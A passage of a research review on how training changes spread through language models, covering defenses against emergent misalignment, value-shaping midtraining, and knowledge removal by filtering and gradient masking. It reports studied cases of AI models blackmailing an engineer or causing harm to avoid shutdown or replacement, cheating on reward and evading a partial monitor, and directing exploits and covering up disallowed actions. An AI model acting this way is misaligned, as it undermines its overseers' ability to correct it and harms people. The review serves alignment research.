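$L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, and $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$ is the same loss averaged over several deliberately misaligned models. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps answers with near-zero loss from dominating the ranking. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.6 under the misaligned ones scores 0.6, while one with losses of 1.0 and 1.1 scores 0.1. The paper calls this selection by perplexity gap, since a higher loss means a higher perplexity.

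The developer doesn't need to know in advance what kind of misalignment the fine-tuning data will cause. For each subject, Kaczér and colleagues used misaligned models trained on the other three. Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent, so the researchers removed answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start.

The next table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions for each amount of added data, again averaged over the four subjects.

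| Added data | 7B, random | 7B, selected | 32B, random | 32B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.8 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 9.6 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A 1% share, which can protect general ability during ordinary fine-tuning, is too little here. Most of the benefit comes from increasing the share to 5%, or about 270 examples. The 32B model needs more than that to bring misalignment close to zero.

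The evidence for the perplexity gap itself is mixed. At a 5% share, ranking without removing refusals did no better than random selection on the 7B model (2.3%) and much worse on the 32B model (11.3%). Kaczér and colleagues didn't test random examples with refusals removed, so removing refusals may account for much of the advantage at this share. Ranking helped more at larger shares. At 20%, random examples raised the 7B model's rate of incoherent answers to 30%, compared with 16% for ranking alone and 13% for ranking with refusals removed. All scores are from single runs, so small differences between methods may be noise.

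A simpler option is to have the original model write the good answers. At a 5% share on the 32B model, this reduced misaligned answers to 5.1%, about as much as selection did, and 1.8% of answers were incoherent, compared with 7.7% for selected data. On the 7B model, it was no better than random data at preventing misalignment, but it improved coherence.

### What the defenses cost

None of the defenses needs much compute. The KL penalty, the feature-distance penalty and the inoculation prompt add almost no compute to fine-tuning, and computing a persona vector takes less than one GPU-hour. Interleaving adds time in proportion to the extra data. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that ranking 10,000 candidates takes about 0.7 GPU-hours. The same ranking could be used for 100 fine-tuning runs, which together take 80 GPU-hours. The ranking estimate excludes the compute needed to train the misaligned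 models.

The larger drawback is that some defenses stop the model from learning harmless tasks. One test swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign could mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols, but accuracy stayed at 0% or 1% with the KL penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where accuracy rose from 41.6% to 44.6%. It therefore seems to interfere most when the right answer contradicts the model's existing predictions, which is often the case when changing a value.

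Reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with persona-vector steering at the strength used in the main tests, accuracy fell to 38%. This is plausibly because the model has to write its own answers during training while the vector distorts them. With interleaving or inoculation prompting, accuracy still reached 91%.

Passing a test after training also doesn't guarantee lasting protection. Soligo and colleagues found that after training with a KL penalty, a small amount of further training without the penalty brought back broad misalignment.

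### When a change of values stays too narrow

A developer who wants to make a model more honest needs the change to reach situations that the training examples don't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic struggled to achieve this. Some of its Claude models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The obvious fix was to train a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate on dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

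| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behavior alone had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons worked far better. The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave advice consistent with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude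 rewrote its answers to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19%.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test also made the test less informative, because it lowered the rate of misbehavior in the test without reducing misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

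Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They therefore trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs before giving it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

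### Telling the model what should follow

Documents can also determine which wider value a model learns from a narrow set of examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on different explanations of the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other's to a love of American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same examples of the preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

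The same approach also reduced more serious misbehavior. Li and colleagues wrote a document about why an AI should accept being replaced, and generated 41 million tokens of text discussing it. They trained models on this text and then on ordinary conversations consistent with it. In tests where an AI email assistant could cause harm to avoid replacement, the misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

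With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations, depending on the model and whether the conversations included reasoning. However, with very many reasoning conversations, Qwen3-32B did about equally well without the documents.

Explanations also made models less likely to twist a rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases when the documents contained only rules, 12% when they added more detailed rules, and 2% when they explained the rules instead.

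These methods are harder to use as targeted edits. Training on documents happens before chat training, so a developer who wants to change a finished model this way would have to repeat the later stages. Training on ethical advice is easier to apply because it starts from a finished chat model.

The results may also depend on the model and the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. Anthropic's documents explain one particular character and the reasons behind its behavior, which may be why their effects lasted.

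*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents may have causes other than narrow generalization. But Lindsey also writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. This suggests that the company can't yet reliably predict how far the effects of changing a model's values will spread.

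### Wanted and unwanted spread

Good behavior can spread from one subject to others just as bad behavior does. OpenAI had earlier found that training a model on bad health advice made it misbehave in other areas. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks than one that had the same amount of training without this data. When all the added examples concerned health, the model also became less deceptive and less likely to exploit loopholes in other subjects.

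The training also made the model harder to corrupt. Prompts that asked it to play a harmful character had less effect, while prompts meant to make it more helpful worked as well as before. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its behavior outside medicine worsened far less than a comparison model's did. But the comparison model had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't yet separate the effect of the beneficial traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

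A developer trying to make a model more honest everywhere wants this spread, but a hospital relaxing one rule about drug doses doesn't, because similar spread could weaken rules about privacy or self-harm. Methods that limit spread do so whether or not it is wanted. For example, mixing the original model's answers to general questions into the training data may limit an improvement in honesty as well as a decline.

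General benchmarks can't show whether an edit changed only the intended behavior. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, one at a time, without making the models less capable. But narrowing Mistral's refusals on safety removed more than half of its refusals on four other topics, and its MMLU score barely changed. A developer who fixes one kind of bad behavior therefore needs to retest the others.

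The most promising approach is probably to define the exception's limits in the training data. The hospital could explain why doctors may discuss doses that the model would withhold from someone in crisis, and train on examples of both. It could also add refusals on nearby topics and test the model on new cases inside and outside the exception. None of these studies tested whether an explanation can keep an exception narrow. The cheese experiment shows that explanations can steer how a preference spreads, but both of its explanations were meant to broaden the preference.

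## Training models so that knowledge can be removed more cleanly

The methods described so far start from a finished model, in which a dangerous subject and harmless related subjects already share weights. A developer who hasn't yet pretrained the model can instead leave the dangerous subject out of the training text, or direct what the model learns about it into weights that can be deleted later. Both methods can remove a subject with little loss of general knowledge, but the model still gets worse at closely related subjects.

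### Leaving the subject out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. However, they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

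A filter that drops whole documents also removes the harmless text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They wanted a model with little knowledge of medicine but plenty of biology. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens, then either kept those tokens in the input without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this removed less knowledge of biology than dropping whole documents did.

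Filtering also worked better in larger models. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The token-filtered models also responded to refusal training better than an unfiltered one, which suggests that a model doesn't have to know a subject to recognize questions it should refuse.

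### Selective Gradient Masking

Filters depend on accurate labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. The model still trains on any hazardous documents the classifier misses.

Shilov and colleagues' alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, keeps all the text but controls which weights learn from it. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology (3.7% of the text) as the subject to remove:

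1. In each block of the model, they reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology.
2. On biology articles, the whole model made predictions, but they set the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learned from these articles.
3. On a random tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved weights while the model made its predictions, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
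4. On the remaining articles, the whole model trained normally.
5. After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero, which deleted what those weights had learned about biology.

They compared the result with a weak filter, which drops only biology articles, and a strict one, which also drops articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table converts each model's loss into training compute, so 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less compute.

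| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters improved general knowledge because the models used the freed compute to train on more general text. Masking instead carried a penalty of about 5% on general knowledge (the paper also gives 6%).

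Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking offers the better trade-off, because it removed more biology than either filter at any given loss on retained text. The finished models support this conclusion less clearly. The weak filter removed nearly as much biology as masking (95% compared with 99%) and did far less damage to neighboring subjects, so a developer concerned mainly with collateral damage might prefer it. But the difference in removal is larger than it looks, because the weakly filtered model retains as much biology as an ordinary model learns with 5% of its training compute, compared with 1% for the masked model.

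Masking has a clearer advantage when labels are wrong. Shilov and colleagues trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabeled. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, all of which a filter would have missed and left for the model to learn from. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled total.

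This is probably because the reserved weights specialize early. Once they handle Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text also updates them most strongly. Leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, but results at that scale are only weak evidence about current models.

The deletion was also hard to reverse. Restoring the Wikipedia model's original performance on biology required fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology text, the same number as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU.

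### Modules that a developer can switch off

In principle, one training run with masking gives a developer both a full version of the model for trusted users, such as biologists, and a restricted version for everyone else. But in the standard setup, the full version had only as much biology knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Looser masking raised this to 70% but made the deletion less complete.

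*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called GRAM, which adds a small feed-forward network, or module, to each layer for every restricted subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module and the shared core both process it, but the module learns from every batch and the core from only about half. When the model trains on general text, a randomly chosen module sometimes runs alongside the core, so that the core works with or without it. The developer can later switch each module on or off.

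The main test of GRAM used models with 800 million weights and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Together, these subjects made up 1% of the training text. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general knowledge and on the restricted subjects, both those left switched on and those switched off. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions that GRAM produced in one.

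MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, did worse. It seemed to remove the subjects, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens restored most of the knowledge.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with a simpler alternative, in which they pretrained a model on general text alone and then trained a low-rank adapter for each subject. With complete labels, this worked about as well as GRAM, but performance generally fell when they switched on several adapters at once. GRAM's modules could run together without this loss.

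GRAM also coped better with missing labels than filtering or adapters did, though it still retained a lot of restricted knowledge. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half the training text, the GRAM model with its modules off had the same loss on restricted subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. With filtering or adapters, the figure was 85%.

Removal became more complete as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM stayed close to filtering across that range. The evidence is weakest for the largest models. Roland and colleagues ran each model of 2 billion weights or more only once, and the 5-billion-weight GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology when its module was on. They attribute this to poorly chosen settings and expect a run with better settings to match filtering.

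### Does separation reduce the damage from later edits?

Selective Gradient Masking can also help test the theory that edits damage other knowledge because that knowledge shares internal structure with the target. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt trained six models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, applying masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. More masking moved the models' representations of biology further from those of other subjects.

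They left the reserved weights in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each model. The methods were RMU; a version of gradient ascent that concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently; and weight divergence, which trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. The table shows how much less damage unlearning did to the most separated models than to the unmasked one, once it had raised the loss on biology by 0.4.

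| Unlearning method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
| RMU | About 4 times less | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times less, within the margin of error | Slightly less, within the margin of error |

The last column is the harder test because the retain set contained no text on these neighboring subjects to protect them directly during unlearning. With weighted gradient ascent, separation still protected them, which matters because a developer can't list every neighboring subject. RMU did so little damage in all six models that the experiment may have been unable to detect a difference.

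The experiment holds the data and the unlearning methods fixed, but it can't vary entanglement alone, because masking changes how the whole model trains. Masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, so the benefit could come partly from where that knowledge is stored.

Differences in the models' initial knowledge of biology may also confound the results. The fully masked model uses nearly the same setup as Shilov and colleagues' full version, which had learned biology poorly. If the fully masked model started with a higher loss on biology, a further rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of forgetting as in the other models. The six models also fall into two groups, with a jump in separation between 40% and 60% masking, so the results don't show a smooth relationship between separation and damage.

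### Knowing where knowledge is stored

If concentrating a subject in known weights helps, developers might get the same benefit in an ordinary model by finding where a fact is stored and editing only there. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this with facts whose location they had chosen. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on 90% of TOFU's questions about fictional authors. They then taught the models the other 10% while updating only a random tenth of the vectors that feed-forward networks use to store information.

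They next made the models forget those last questions by editing either the same vectors or a different random tenth. Across four unlearning methods, editing the same vectors gave no detectable advantage. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the score for the balance between forgetting and retention was 0.619 when editing the same vectors and 0.625 when editing the different ones. With five runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

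Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, got a more encouraging result. They inserted the personal details of invented people into chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion weights. Existing unlearning methods barely targeted those weights, and the best scored 0.515 in the main test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers restricted the gradient difference method to exactly those weights, it gave the best combination of forgetting and retention. It also made forgotten email addresses harder to recover, although one existing method made phone and license numbers just as hard to recover.

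A difference in design may explain the disagreement. Boglioni and colleagues stored knowledge about the people to forget and the people to keep in separate weights, so an edit confined to the first set of weights couldn't directly change the second. In Lee and colleagues' models, knowledge about the retained authors could be stored anywhere, including in the vectors that held knowledge about the forgotten ones. If so, knowing where the target knowledge is stored would help only when the retained knowledge is stored elsewhere, which masking during pretraining tries to ensure. The comparison in *LACUNA* also doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the restricted edit used a different loss from the methods it was compared with.

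Knowing almost exactly where a model stores a fact can still be a poor guide to where to edit it. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) located invented facts with a score of 0.981 on the same scale, but the storage location was the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 facts. Editing through a low-rank adapter worked better for 35 of the 36.

### Neighbors, later requests and values

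Separation during pretraining doesn't remove the overlap between subjects that share content. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured this overlap by removing medicine from models and testing them on biology. Their own method filters out medical documents and also takes a gradient-ascent step on some of them after every 50 training steps. The table gives results for models with about 1 billion weights. The middle columns show how much the loss on correct exam answers rose compared with an unfiltered model, and the last column shows how much medical text it took to bring the model back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

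| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

Even document filtering, which never pushes the model away from anything, raised the loss on biology by a third as much as the loss on medicine. DETER was more selective, raising the loss on biology by only about a seventh as much. It also held up far better under fine-tuning, but the 2 million tokens involved are only about 0.01% of the text these models trained on.

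The developer also has to choose the subject before pretraining. A company that later receives a deletion request, or discovers dangerous knowledge in its model, still needs an ordinary edit unless it separated that subject in advance. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM worked with weights reserved for 20 topics, though removal became somewhat less complete as the number of topics grew.

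Developers can isolate unwanted behavior in removable weights even after pretraining. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles that it could also pass by cheating. Their monitor caught only one form of cheating. When they penalized the cheating it caught, the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of its attempts. When they instead let flagged answers update only a removable set of weights, then deleted those weights, cheating fell to nearly zero. The share of puzzles the model solved was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

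That method needs a monitor that can flag at least some examples of the behavior, and cheating on a test is much easier to flag than giving slightly too much weight to a promise. None of these experiments tested whether one value or refusal policy could be separated from another. Refusals may be especially hard to separate. The repair experiments suggested that refusals on different topics probably share a mechanism, so deleting the part that handles one topic could weaken the rest.
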